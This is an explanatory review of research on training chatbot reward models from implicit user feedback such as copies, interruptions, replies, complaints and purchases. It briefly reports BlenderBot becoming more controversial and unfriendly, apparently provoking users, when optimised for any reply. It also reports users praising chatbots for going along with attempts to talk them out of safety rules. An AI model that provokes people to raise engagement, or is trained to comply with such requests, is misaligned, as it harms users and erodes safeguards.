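ImplicitRM, a method from Wang and colleagues' 2026 paper on implicit feedback, tries to handle this unevenness by estimating the probability s that each response satisfied the user and the probability t that the user was inclined to act, for instance by copying a response if they liked it. The researchers, from the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu and several universities, divide responses into four groups.

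| | Inclined to act | Not inclined to act |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | Copied | Not copied |
| Dissatisfied | Not copied | Not copied |

A copied response must belong in the top left. An uncopied one could be in any of the other three groups, and the current values of s and t determine how likely each is. If s is 80% and t is 30%, for example, the chance of a copy is 24%. Once the developer sees that there was no copy, the probability that the user was satisfied but not inclined to act is

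s(1 − t) / (1 − s·t) = 0.56 / 0.76 ≈ 74%

The probability that the user was dissatisfied but inclined to act is about 8%, and the probability of neither is about 18%.

Training alternates between two steps. ImplicitRM first calculates these probabilities for a batch of responses and holds them fixed. It then updates two small neural networks, one for s and one for t. The satisfaction network treats the uncopied response in the example as 74% good and 26% bad, instead of entirely bad. The other network uses the same probabilities to learn how inclined the user was to act. The new values of s and t are then used to calculate the next group probabilities.

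Wang and colleagues tested the method on three public datasets. HelpSteer contains helpfulness ratings, UltraFeedback contains GPT-4's scores, and PKU-SafeRLHF contains ratings of how harmful responses are. The researchers converted each rating to good or bad, hid all the bad labels and some of the good ones, and trained reward models on what remained. The table shows R², the share of the variation in the true labels that each reward model explained.

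| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive (no copy means bad) | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.59 |
| Doubly robust | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Best competing method | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.75 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.79 |

Simple weighting helped little because it still treated every uncopied response as bad. An existing method for learning with wrong labels already achieved most of the improvement on UltraFeedback, from 0.15 to 0.48. Standard positive-unlabelled methods reached up to 0.47. ImplicitRM added another 0.04 or 0.05.

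The advantage over the naive method was greatest when few satisfied users gave feedback. On UltraFeedback, the gap in R² was about 0.65 when 10% of good responses had a visible label and 0.10 when 90% did. Even 10% is much higher than the rate of hearts at Meta AI.

Wang and colleagues also used the reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to train chatbots. On HarmBench, a test of responses to harmful requests, one chatbot responded safely 93% of the time when trained with ImplicitRM, 91% with the best competing method and 84% with the naive one. But the researchers assumed that users copy safe responses. Someone who asks for dangerous instructions may be more likely to copy an answer that provides them.

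### Does ImplicitRM correct for selection?

The paper includes a theorem that ImplicitRM's training objective is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the objective developers would use if they knew every user's satisfaction. The theorem assumes that the group probabilities are correct. But to calculate them correctly, developers must know the true probability of satisfaction, which is what the reward model is supposed to learn.

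The training cycle may not correct wrong initial estimates. Let s be the share of responses that are satisfactory and t the share of those that users copy. Suppose that all responses look alike and users copy 24% of them, all satisfactory. An s of 80% and a t of 30% fit this perfectly, but so do 60% and 40%, or 30% and 80%. If the cycle starts from 60% and 40%, it puts the chance that an uncopied response was satisfactory at 0.36/0.76, or about 47%. Averaging over the copied and uncopied responses then gives 0.24 + 0.76 × 0.47, or 60% again, so the estimate of s stays at 60% even if the true value is 80%.

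Responses with different features give the networks more to learn from, but the copies still reveal only the product of s and t. Swapping the two networks' outputs would fit the data equally well, so something other than the fit must determine which network ends up measuring satisfaction, perhaps the networks' starting values, the limits of what such small networks can represent, or when training stops.

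The experiments hardly test whether ImplicitRM can correct for differences in how readily satisfied users act. Wang and colleagues first assumed that every satisfied user acts, then hid good labels at random until the desired share remained. A good response about code was therefore as likely to keep its label as an equally good letter. This makes the known positives a representative sample of all good responses, as standard positive-unlabelled learning requires. ImplicitRM's lead over those standard methods must therefore come from something other than correcting for these differences.

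Wang and colleagues also ran ablations, disabling one part of the method at a time. When they ruled out satisfied users who didn't act, R² on UltraFeedback fell from 0.52 to 0.45. When they stopped the method from learning how inclined users were to act, it fell to 0.39. They conclude that both parts matter. But under their own formulas, ruling out satisfied users who didn't act makes every uncopied response bad, so the satisfaction network should learn exactly what the naive method learns and score about 0.15, not 0.45. (The paper's text and table disagree about which version is which, but 0.39 would also be far too high.) Either the researchers implemented that version differently from how they describe it, or something else, such as the training settings, accounts for much of the improvement over the naive method.

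### Tests with real users

The Cisco and ImplicitRM papers both start from complete labels and simulate the missing feedback. Morandi and Viswanathan leave confirming their results on a labelled production system to future work. The closest live tests come from recommender systems, where users choose whether to answer occasional surveys about what they have watched or read.

Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues describe such a test at Google in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (2020). Users answered about 2% of the surveys, and satisfied users were more likely to answer, so κ was below 1. The researchers trained one network to predict both a user's satisfaction and whether they would answer, and used the second prediction to weight the survey answers. They capped the weights at both ends to keep a few rare answers from dominating.

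The new model then helped choose recommendations for real users. Compared with an unweighted model, it reduced what Christakopoulou and colleagues call unsatisfying engagement. The reduction was largest among users who seldom answered surveys, while those who answered most often had slightly more unsatisfying experiences than before. Developers would hope for this pattern, since weighting is meant to give people who rarely respond more influence on the model. The result is good evidence that weighting can improve a product. But the propensities depended only on the user, the item and the circumstances, so the method could not correct for how satisfaction itself affected whether similar users answered.

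TikTok tested a similar method on surveys shown between videos. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, trained a model to predict who would answer and used its predictions to weight the survey data. Among the quarter of users least likely to answer, a model trained on the weighted data could tell a disliked video from another video 86% of the time, compared with 71% for a model trained on the unweighted data. These figures could be measured only for people who did answer.

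In live tests, the share of survey answers in which users called a video inappropriate fell by 3.5%, and the share in which they objected to sexual content fell by 1.4%. When Yu and colleagues weighted the answers to represent everyone who had seen the survey, the fall in objections to sexual content was 3.9%. They regard this larger fall as further evidence that the method works. However, the weights came from the same response model they had used in training, so any error in its estimates of who did not answer would also affect the test.

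After TikTok launched the full system, reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%. These measures are more convincing because they don't depend on the survey weights, but the system also included other changes to the model, which may have contributed to the drops. Neither company measured the satisfaction of a random sample of people who had ignored the surveys, so neither could check whether the weighted answers matched what those people thought.

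## Can what the user does next replace the missing rating?

A user who never rates an answer still responds to it by using it, asking again, complaining or leaving. A developer who relies on these actions no longer needs to know who chooses to rate, but must decide what each action means.

### How Alexa learned from interruptions

Amazon was already doing this for its voice assistant, Alexa, in 2020. Liu, Guo and colleagues' undated review of the work, *A Self-Learning Framework for Large-Scale Conversational AI Systems*, gives the example of a user who asks for the song "Fearless" and gets the one by Pink Floyd. The user says "stop", repeats the request, gets Pink Floyd again, and finally asks for "Fearless" by Taylor Swift. The user never rates anything, but the interruptions suggest that the assistant chose the wrong song, and the last request identifies the right one.

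Park, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Scalable Framework for Learning From Implicit User Feedback*, turned such exchanges into training data to improve the part of Alexa that interprets transcribed requests. This part decides, for example, whether "play" refers to music, a video or an audiobook.

1. One program flagged requests that seemed to have left the user dissatisfied. Possible signs include interrupting, cancelling, starting the next request with "no", and rephrasing. Another program detected which requests were rephrasings of earlier ones.
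2. A model filtered out failures that a different interpretation was unlikely to fix.
3. When a rephrased request succeeded, the researchers assumed that its interpretation was also the right one for the original request. A second model learned from more than 8 million such pairs, then picked new interpretations for other failed requests, including those that nobody had rephrased.
4. The corrected requests became training data for a model that reorders Alexa's candidate interpretations.

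The updated system chose the same interpretation as the old one for more than 99% of requests. Experts compared the two on 2,000 requests where they differed. They judged the new interpretation better in 367 cases and worse in 196, and saw no difference in nearly all the others. In a live test on about 20 kinds of request, the share of requests flagged as failures fell from 72.9% to 42.2% where the two systems differed. This looks like a larger improvement, but the program that flagged these failures had also selected the failures used for training, so any mistakes it made about users' reactions would affect both the training and the test.

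Correctly detecting a failure doesn't show which part of the system to repair. When experts examined 1,000 flagged requests, they traced 30% to speech recognition and 14% to misinterpretation. In another 25%, Alexa had interpreted the request correctly but responded badly, and in the remaining 31% the experts couldn't tell what had happened. The filter in step 2 raised the share of misinterpretations to 39%.

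Liu and colleagues describe a later system that rewrites some requests before Alexa interprets them, for example by adding "by Taylor Swift" for a user who has made that correction before. If users keep interrupting the result, the system stops using that rewrite. A model evaluates each response using the two exchanges before it and the two after. About 93% of the feedback on failed requests was implicit, so a system that relied on spoken praise and complaints would have missed nearly all of it.

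To measure the benefit, Amazon left a random 2% of eligible requests unchanged. Over six weeks, the system rewrote about 5% of all requests, and these failed about 18% less often than the unchanged ones. Amazon also had annotators judge a sample of 20,000 requests. They found 17.1% fewer failures, compared with the model's estimate of 19.8%. This is better evidence than the 2020 live test because the annotators reached nearly the same figure without using the model's output.

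Music requests suit this method unusually well because listeners know within seconds whether they are hearing the right song, and they have to act to stop the wrong one. Liu and colleagues can therefore reasonably treat a long stretch of uninterrupted listening as satisfaction. Inaction after a request for a spreadsheet formula is weaker evidence, since the user doesn't have to do anything to stop a wrong formula.

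### Feedback in users' own words

People who are unhappy with a chatbot's answer often reply to it. *Learning from Naturally Occurring Feedback* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2024) divides such replies into five types. One of the three researchers read 223 conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and found 101 pieces of feedback in 77 of them.

| Type of feedback | Example | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | The user makes the same request in different words | 37 |
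| Asking for clarification | "Was it like that?" | 24 |
| Pointing out an error and how to fix it | "No, I wanted…" | 18 |
| Pointing out an error only | "That's incorrect" | 13 |
| Praise or thanks | "Thank you!" | 9 |

The paper later appeared as *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, which reports higher rates that cover only conversations with more than one exchange.

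To collect feedback on a larger scale, the researchers gave a language model, Mixtral, the definitions of the five types and asked it to quote every passage that contained feedback and name its type. A script then discarded any quotation missing from the user's messages. On the hand-labelled conversations, Mixtral returned 134 passages, of which 58 were correct, and these made up just over half of the feedback. Some of the errors were debatable. For example, after the chatbot had explained how it worked, one user asked, "Can I make you on my own computer?" Mixtral labelled this a request for missing information, while the researcher considered it a new question. The definitions were essential. When the researchers left them out and asked only for passages that showed how satisfied the user was, Mixtral returned 693 passages, and none matched the hand labels.

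Across the full collection, Mixtral extracted about 174,000 pieces of feedback, with roughly 15 negative for every positive. Don-Yehiya and colleagues fine-tuned three small language models on about 8,400 examples of positive feedback. A human annotator preferred the fine-tuned versions to the originals in 69% to 82% of comparisons. But the originals were trained only to predict text, not to chat, so almost any chatbot conversations might have helped. To test this, the researchers trained the largest model on the same number of randomly chosen examples.

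| Judge | Wins after training on praised responses | Wins after training on random responses |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 78% | 75% |
| Reward model Eurus | 70% | 64% |
| Reward model FsfairX | 72% | 68% |

Most of the improvement came from training on chatbot conversations of any kind. Choosing the praised ones added 3 to 6 points, and further training on both praise and complaints added another 1 to 4.

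### What closer annotation found

Don-Yehiya and colleagues annotated only the messages that contained feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* uses the same five types but labels every user message after the first in 109 conversations, 75 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 34 from WildChat. More than half of these messages contained feedback, and very little of it was praise. In WildChat, 30 of the 34 users gave feedback in their second message.

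These figures probably overstate how common feedback is. The LMSYS conversations were ones in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had already found feedback. The WildChat conversations were selected at random, but there were only 34 of them.

The researchers then tested whether GPT-4o-mini, a small, older OpenAI model, could find the feedback by reading the whole conversation. It found 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 61% of the messages it flagged did contain some. At those rates, if 50 of 100 messages contained feedback, the model would flag about 29 messages, 18 of them correctly. A developer who treated the other 71 as free of feedback would be wrong about 32 of them. Even on short excerpts that always ended in feedback, GPT-4o-mini found only 69% of it. A newer model would probably do better.

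Praise caused a different problem. The researchers used software to score the toxicity of 6,000 user prompts, some followed by praise, some by complaints and some chosen at random. In both collections, the prompts followed by praise were slightly more toxic than the others. When the researchers read examples, they found that users tended to praise the chatbot when it went along with an improper request. In LMSYS, many of these users were trying to talk the chatbot out of its safety rules, and their praise encouraged it to continue. A developer who rewards praised responses would also reward some of this compliance.

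For this reason, the researchers concentrated on complaints. They took prompts whose answers had drawn one and had GPT-4o-mini write new responses, either from the prompt alone or with the original answer and the complaint included. They fine-tuned two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on 20,000 conversations with new responses. For comparison, they trained on new responses to random prompts, and tried KTO, a method that makes praised responses more likely and criticised ones less likely without rewriting them.

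GPT-4 scored the results on two tests. MT-Bench has 80 fairly short questions, each with a follow-up, while WildBench has longer and harder requests from real users. The table shows the scores after training on WildChat.

| Training | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| KTO on praise and complaints | 6.15 | 5.08 | 24.3 | 11.7 |
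| New responses to random prompts | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New responses where users had complained | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the complaint in view | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Using the content of complaints gave the best results on MT-Bench but the worst of the three rewriting methods on WildBench. With LMSYS data, it again did worse on WildBench, and only Vicuna improved on MT-Bench. Choosing prompts that had drawn complaints, without using what the complaints said, helped only Vicuna, and only on MT-Bench. Much of the improvement over the original models, especially for Mistral, came from imitating GPT-4o-mini.

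The researchers suggest that complaints often add a requirement missing from the original prompt. A model trained on responses that meet such requirements may learn to guess at unstated wishes, which could help with a short question but do harm when the user has already given detailed instructions.

### Is the feedback too noisy to use?

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* concludes that real users' feedback is hard to learn from because it is so noisy. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* replies that the feedback is useful and that LLM judges undervalue it, since they often prefer an answer that doesn't fix the user's problem.

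This could explain one of the earlier paper's results. When a reward model compared the two kinds of rewritten response for LMSYS prompts, the version informed by the complaint won only 19% of the time if the model was given just the original prompt, but 48% if it was also given the complaint. The training results are harder to explain this way, because GPT-4 judged both tests, but complaints improved the scores on only one. Judges tend to be less reliable on problems they can't solve themselves, so GPT-4 may have been more biased on the harder WildBench requests. Human ratings of the WildBench answers would help settle the question. The 2026 paper can't settle it, because it tests whether a complaint helps a model revise one answer and presents the benefit to training only as an expectation.

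Feedback can be accurate and still mislead. Gemini 3 Flash judged that only 48% of the complaints extracted from real conversations would apply to everyone who asked the same question, and a human annotator agreed with 86% of a sample of these judgments. The remaining complaints may describe exactly what one person wanted, but they become noise when a developer uses them to train a model for everyone.

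The best evidence that logged reactions can still be useful comes from *WildReward*, a reward model trained on WildChat without ratings or annotators' comparisons. In a sample of 10,000 follow-up messages, 82% expressed no opinion of the previous response, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. A language model sorted the follow-ups into five levels, from explicit rejection to explicit satisfaction, and used the neutral middle level whenever the evidence was weak. The researchers then discarded the neutral cases and numbered the remaining levels from 1 to 4.

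For each response, the reward model estimates the probability that its level y is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The reward is

1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)

which equals the expected level. If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1, for example, the reward is 2.6. This uses the order of the levels without assuming that they are equally far apart in training.

The larger version of the new reward model chose the better response 69.7% of the time on the hardest part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model can pick out factual responses despite differences in style and length. The best of eight conventional reward models scored 62.8%. On RewardBench, a more general test, the new model scored 86.0%, while the best conventional one scored 95.1%. With the same amount of data, reward models trained on reactions from ten times as many users were consistently more accurate.

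The researchers also used the reward model to train a small Llama 3.1 chatbot, whose average score across six tests rose from 58.1 to 62.6. A conventional reward model raised it to 60.4. The largest gains were on tests scored by LLM judges, but accuracy also rose from 83.6% to 87.9% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. GSM8K answers are either right or wrong, so bias in the LLM judges can't explain that gain.

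With so little explicit praise to learn from, the researchers had to find positive labels elsewhere. They labelled relevant follow-up questions as positive because they took them as a sign of engagement. They also relabelled about 12,000 neutral cases as positive because the user had praised a response on a similar topic within two turns. They checked 20 of these cases, and 90% supported the relabelling. Don-Yehiya and colleagues, by contrast, class a request for clarification as negative, because the user is asking for something the answer should have included. Someone who asks "And what if the column contains text?" may be interested in the answer or may have found a gap in it, so the two methods could give the same message opposite labels.

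Hindsight distillation trains a model to answer initially as it would have after seeing the user's reply, without labeling each reply good or bad. It still requires a reply, though, and discarding the 82% of follow-ups that expressed no opinion has the same weakness as discarding unrated responses.

### Rewards that change how a chatbot behaves

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tried cruder signals, such as whether the user replied and how long the reply was. They used 3.1 million messages that BlenderBot had sent during its public deployment. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict from the conversation and a possible chatbot message whether the user would respond in the desired way. The chatbot then generated 20 possible messages and sent the one with the highest score.

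Crowdworkers compared these messages with the ordinary chatbot's. A language model also checked 200 messages of each kind for undesirable behaviour, and its judgments matched the researchers' more than 90% of the time. Net preference in the table is the percentage of comparisons the new message won minus the percentage it lost.

| Signal the chatbot was trying to get | Net preference | Controversial | Unfriendly |
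|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary chatbot) | – | 17% | 9% |
| Any reply | −1 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| A reply of at least 20 words | +12 | 17% | 12.5% |
| A positive reply of at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6% |
| A joyful reply of at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6% |

Trying to get any reply made the chatbot more controversial and unfriendly, and crowdworkers liked it no better than before. Pang and colleagues suggest that it may have been provoking people into replying. The increase in controversial messages was 15 in 200, so some of it could be chance. Aiming for long replies produced the messages crowdworkers liked best, but also more unfriendly ones, perhaps because angry users may write at length.

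Aiming for joy halved the share of controversial messages. This isn't always an improvement because, as the researchers point out, a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects such as injustice. Every signal they tried also made the chatbot seek information from the user more often, in 41% to 60% of its messages, compared with about a third for the ordinary chatbot. More questions may suit someone who wants company but would annoy someone who only wants a working formula.

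### When the user leaves

A developer who rewards any reply treats leaving as failure. This may be reasonable for a chatbot built for conversation, but every conversation ends, so the last response is always labelled bad. For Alexa, Liu and colleagues make the opposite assumption, that a user who listens without interrupting is happy. With a chatbot that answers questions, either assumption can be wrong, because the log looks the same whether the user was satisfied or gave up.

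Many conversations end after one answer. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, this left Don-Yehiya and colleagues only 334,319 of the million conversations in which to look for feedback. Suppose that 3,300 of 10,000 users send a second message, and that a perfect detector finds that the first answer satisfied 60% of them, or 1,980 people. The share of all users satisfied by the first answer could then be anywhere from 20%, if none of the 6,700 who left were satisfied, to 87%, if all of them were. Even a perfect detector can't narrow this range, because the users who left wrote nothing more for it to analyze.

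Users who stay don't always object to mistakes either. Don-Yehiya and colleagues looked at 100 conversations with a chatbot from 2019 and found only 11 pieces of feedback, although annotators had marked 48 errors. Even if each piece of feedback responded to a different error, users let 37 errors pass without comment.

Whether the user comes back is of little help in judging individual answers. The small effect Apple found for its voice assistant was detectable across thousands of people, but one person's absence is very weak evidence that an answer failed.

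Some developers can track what happens to an answer after the conversation ends. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, measures whether the assistant's edits remain in the user's code. An edit that remains may still contain an unnoticed mistake, but its survival is better evidence of quality than a missing rating. Developers usually have no comparable measure when a chatbot gives advice on a tax form or a difficult letter, because they can't see what the user does with the advice.

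## How can a model learn from users' corrections directly?

Users who reply to a chatbot's answer often say exactly what was wrong with it. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) gives the example of a user who asks, "Answer with YES or NO: Is water wet?" The chatbot replies, "YES, water is wet," and the user objects, "I said YES or NO only."

If a developer records this objection as a thumbs-down, only the label Y = 0 remains. That label covers the whole answer, so training on it makes the correct "YES" less likely along with the three unnecessary words. It also omits the reason for the objection, since a wrong or rude answer would get the same 0. JUICER kept the reason by training a separate corrector to rewrite bad replies, while hindsight distillation needs neither a corrector nor a rewritten answer.

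### How hindsight distillation works

1. The developer takes three things from the log: the conversation x up to the response, the response y, and the user's next message o.
2. The developer gives the model x again, this time with o attached and a note that this future message should guide the answer.
3. The model doesn't write a new answer. It calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of the old one (a token is a word or part of a word), both with and without o.
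4. The training signal for token i is the difference between the two log-probabilities:

A_i = log π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) − log π(y_i | x, y_<i)

Here π is the model's probability and y_<i is the part of the response before token i. Training makes tokens with a positive A_i more likely and tokens with a negative A_i less likely when the model is given only x.

In the "Is water wet?" example, the user's objection reinforces the answer and penalises the filler. Suppose the model gives "YES" a probability of 90% without the objection and 95% with it. The signal for "YES" is then log(0.95/0.90), or about +0.05. If the probability of a comma after "YES" falls from 60% to 3%, the comma's signal is log(0.03/0.60), or about −3. Training therefore leaves "YES" almost unchanged and strongly discourages the comma, which makes the model more likely to stop after one word.

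The procedure is a form of distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's probabilities. Here the same model serves as both, but only the teacher's input includes the user's reply.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also derive a link between the signal and user satisfaction. They assume that users choose replies according to the reward each brings, and that the model updates its probabilities by Bayes' rule. The average signal for a whole response then equals the user's reward minus a normalising term. This only weakly supports the method, because the normalising term also depends on the response, so a higher signal needn't mean a higher reward. A model that followed Bayes' rule literally would treat the objection as evidence of which answer provoked it, and would make "YES, water is wet" more likely. The researchers call their assumptions idealised, and the support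 for the method comes from its results.

### What the training achieved

The researchers used WildFeedback, a set of about 20,000 WildChat conversations selected for signs of feedback. About 6,000 had only one exchange, and the other 14,000 supplied about 50,000 replies from real users. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had written the answers, so the four small models in the experiment learned from corrections of other models' mistakes.

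The table shows scores before and after training. AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often an LLM judge prefers a model's answers to reference answers, adjusted for length. IFEval measures how often a model follows instructions that software can check, such as a word limit. Arena-Hard uses an LLM to judge answers to difficult requests, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, maths and code | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
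|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B, instruction-tuned | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo 3 7B, also preference-tuned | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Most of the gains are small. IFEval has 541 prompts, so Qwen3-8B's improvement of 1.1 points is about six prompts. The largest gain, 8.2 points for Qwen3-4B on AlpacaEval, was scored by an LLM judge, and the same model got worse at hard maths and coding requests. Still, all four models improved on IFEval, which uses no LLM judge.

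Imitation of GPT-4 can't explain these gains. Simply fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on the logged answers lowered its AlpacaEval score from 37.9 to 18.9 and its IFEval score from 81.9 to 73.2. A further control, with replies swapped between conversations, would show how much of the improvement depends on what each user wrote.

### Uninformative replies and silent users

Many user replies have nothing to do with the previous answer. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for an email to a teammate and then asks, "What is 27*4?" Knowing about the second question hardly changes how the model would write the email, so the signal is close to zero for every token. Across a set of such examples, Kleine Buening and colleagues found little or no signal, with an occasional weak positive one where the model had been unsure of a word. The developer therefore doesn't have to label or filter out these replies.

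The researchers tested this on 14,000 conversations drawn at random from WildChat. Qwen3-8B still improved, from 49.3 to 50.7 on AlpacaEval and from 83.9 to 84.5 on IFEval, but the gains were about half as large as with the selected conversations. Its score on hard maths and coding requests fell from 14.0 to 13.4.

If the user never replies, there is no o and nothing to compare. The developer leaves that response out without judging whether it was good or bad, which avoids errors from filling in missing labels but doesn't avoid selection bias. Suppose 10,000 people receive a spreadsheet formula with an explanation underneath. Nine thousand like the explanation, copy the formula and leave. Of the 1,000 who don't like the explanation, 60 write back to ask for just the formula. Training on those 60 replies discourages explanations, although nine in ten users wanted one. Selective replies no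 longer distort a predicted probability of satisfaction, but they determine which corrections the model trains on and how often.

### Corrections the model could not have guessed

Hindsight distillation scores only the words that the model or another chatbot wrote. This works well when the model already often produces the better answer, such as a bare "YES", but it may work badly when the user supplies something new.

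Hao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation*, measured this with maths problems, using reference solutions in place of user feedback. They let a model attempt each problem 128 times and grouped the problems by how often it succeeded. They compared two kinds of distillation. In one, a teacher given information from the reference solution scored the model's own attempts, much as in hindsight distillation. In the other, the teacher wrote new solutions for the model to imitate.

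Scoring the model's own attempts worked better than having it imitate the teacher's solutions on problems that it already solved more than 60% of the time. On problems that it had never solved, scoring barely helped, while imitation improved the model substantially. The pattern was similar for invented facts such as "Sne's coach is Cour". With scoring, longer answers took longer to learn, because the teacher could guide the later words only once the earlier ones had begun to appear in the model's attempts.

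One method is to keep the model's text up to the mistake, have the teacher rewrite only the faulty passage, and train the model on the rewritten part. This beat the strongest competing methods by 5.65% on maths and 2.65% on code. The results suggest that a chatbot trained with hindsight distillation will learn an instruction such as "be brief" much faster than a fact it had no way of knowing.

### Who should a correction apply to?

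In one message, a user might complain that a formula adds up the wrong column, ask for a worked example because they are a beginner, and request a birthday poem. The correction applies to everyone who asks the original question, but the worked example suits only some tasks and some people, and the poem is unrelated to the formula. Plain hindsight distillation uses the whole message as guidance, so it may teach the model to include worked examples for everyone.

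*Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes SLIFT, a method that splits the user's message into separate points and sorts them by their relation to the original request. A point is a "Fix" if every fully valid answer must satisfy it. For example, "I said YES or NO only" is a Fix because the question had already set that condition. A point is a "Spec" if a valid answer could satisfy it but doesn't have to, and "Null" if it is vague, contradicts the request or asks for something else. The model does the sorting itself and is instructed not to treat the user's later complaint as proof that the original request required the change.

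Qwen3-8B classified 19% of the points from real conversations as Fix, 43% as Spec and 38% as Null. The Spec and Null points, 81% of the total, were therefore unsuitable as rules for every answer to the same request. An LLM judge checked a sample and agreed with 83% to 85% of the decisions in each category.

SLIFT then trains two adapters, which are small sets of extra weights added to an otherwise unchanged model. The Generalist learns from the Fix points by hindsight distillation, with a penalty for drifting from the original model. The Specialist learns from the Spec points. It reads a request and the Generalist's answer, then either approves the answer or suggests a small change, which the Generalist makes. In one example, the Generalist had written an adequate email to a manager, and the Specialist suggested making it easier for a busy reader to scan.

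Li and colleagues trained on 15,000 examples from WildFB, the real-user data behind *WildReward*.

| Training | IFEval, Qwen3-8B | AlpacaEval, Qwen3-8B | IFEval, Ministral 3 14B | AlpacaEval, Ministral 3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6 | 44.5 | 65.9 | 63.8 |
| Plain hindsight distillation | 79.8 | 41.8 | 63.5 | 60.8 |
| Generalist alone | 84.4 | 47.0 | 67.3 | 64.3 |
| Fix and Spec points both in the Generalist | 82.9 | 44.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 |
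| Full SLIFT | 86.4 | 47.7 | 69.7 | 66.4 |

Plain distillation made both models worse here, but Kleine Buening and colleagues found that it improved Qwen3-8B. The two teams used different selections from WildChat. Li and colleagues also trained the plain version through an adapter and may have tuned it less carefully than their own method. The table is therefore stronger evidence that SLIFT works than that plain distillation fails, at least until someone runs both methods on the same data with equal care.

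The table also only partly supports the idea that optional requests should stay out of the model's default behaviour. Adding the Spec points to the Generalist erased nearly all of Qwen3-8B's gains but slightly improved Ministral. Having the Specialist check each answer helped both models. That check depends on recognising when an answer needs no change. Without training examples of such answers, Qwen3-8B's IFEval score fell to 72.2.

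With simulated users, the average score on a set of new tasks rose from 49.2 to 55.9 for Qwen3-8B and from 49.8 to 53.2 for Ministral. But simulated feedback is much easier to learn from than real feedback. An LLM judge rated the first piece of feedback relevant, specific and actionable in 97% of simulated tasks but only 50% of real ones.

SLIFT separates what every answer needs from what only some answers need, but it doesn't keep track of individual users. The Specialist can't identify a returning user who asked for a vegan recipe yesterday, and its instructions forbid it to assume preferences that aren't evident in the request or the answer.

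Learning individual preferences requires a record of each user. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), researchers at Meta train models on real conversations, using each person's long-term history and the feedback they write in their own words. They report clear improvements over strong alternatives when they measure results user by user, and the written feedback helped with reasoning and other tasks. They trained on a fixed collection of conversations and expect much larger gains from a deployed model that keeps learning from its users, but they have not tested this.

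Kleine Buening and colleagues tested continual learning with simulated users. Qwen3-4B wrote summaries for a user who wanted them short, casual and suitable for beginners. After 50 replies from this user, a judge preferred the trained model's summaries to the original's more than 85% of the time, and after 200 replies more than 95%. When the user's preferences reversed after 250 replies, the model soon adapted. But another Qwen model played both the user and the judge, and the simulated user commented on every summary, whereas a real person who complained once a week would take about a year to leave 50 comments.

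### A shopping assistant that learns from purchases and criticism

*Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) combines purchases, which show whether a shopping assistant succeeded, with complaints, which can show why it failed. The data came from logs of real customers using Jingyan, an assistant on the Chinese shopping site JD.com.

The researchers first trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning on about 6,300 sessions that had ended in a purchase. The model ranked products, and its reward depended on where it placed the one the customer had bought. The reward was 1 for first place, 0.63 for second and 0.5 for third. This stage therefore used no information from people who left without buying.

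The second stage used about 7,400 reactions that customers gave during conversations. A language model sorted them into types, explained what had gone wrong and discarded those that were changes of topic. About two thirds of the rest stated requirements that the assistant could have inferred from the customer's profile or common sense. The teacher received each reaction and its explanation, then scored new answers that the student had generated without them.

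| Training | Purchased product ranked first | Purchased product in top ten | Complaint resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 61.0% | 54.7% |
| Purchases only | 41.1% | 85.7% | 56.8% |
| Reactions only | 27.8% | 59.6% | 60.1% |
| Purchases, then reactions | 42.1% | 89.1% | 60.2% |

Purchases mostly improved the ranking, and reactions mostly improved the answers. The feedback came from real customers, but they never used the retrained assistant. The researchers tested it on old sessions, and an LLM judge decided whether each new answer resolved the complaint.

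For the last message in a session, the method uses the presence or absence of a purchase in place of a reply, which again counts silence as disapproval. In one of the paper's own examples, a customer wanted only clothes that could arrive the same day. The original assistant listed sets that would arrive the next day, and the customer neither replied nor bought anything. The paper describes this as "a complete rejection of the recommendation", although the customer may have just postponed the purchase.

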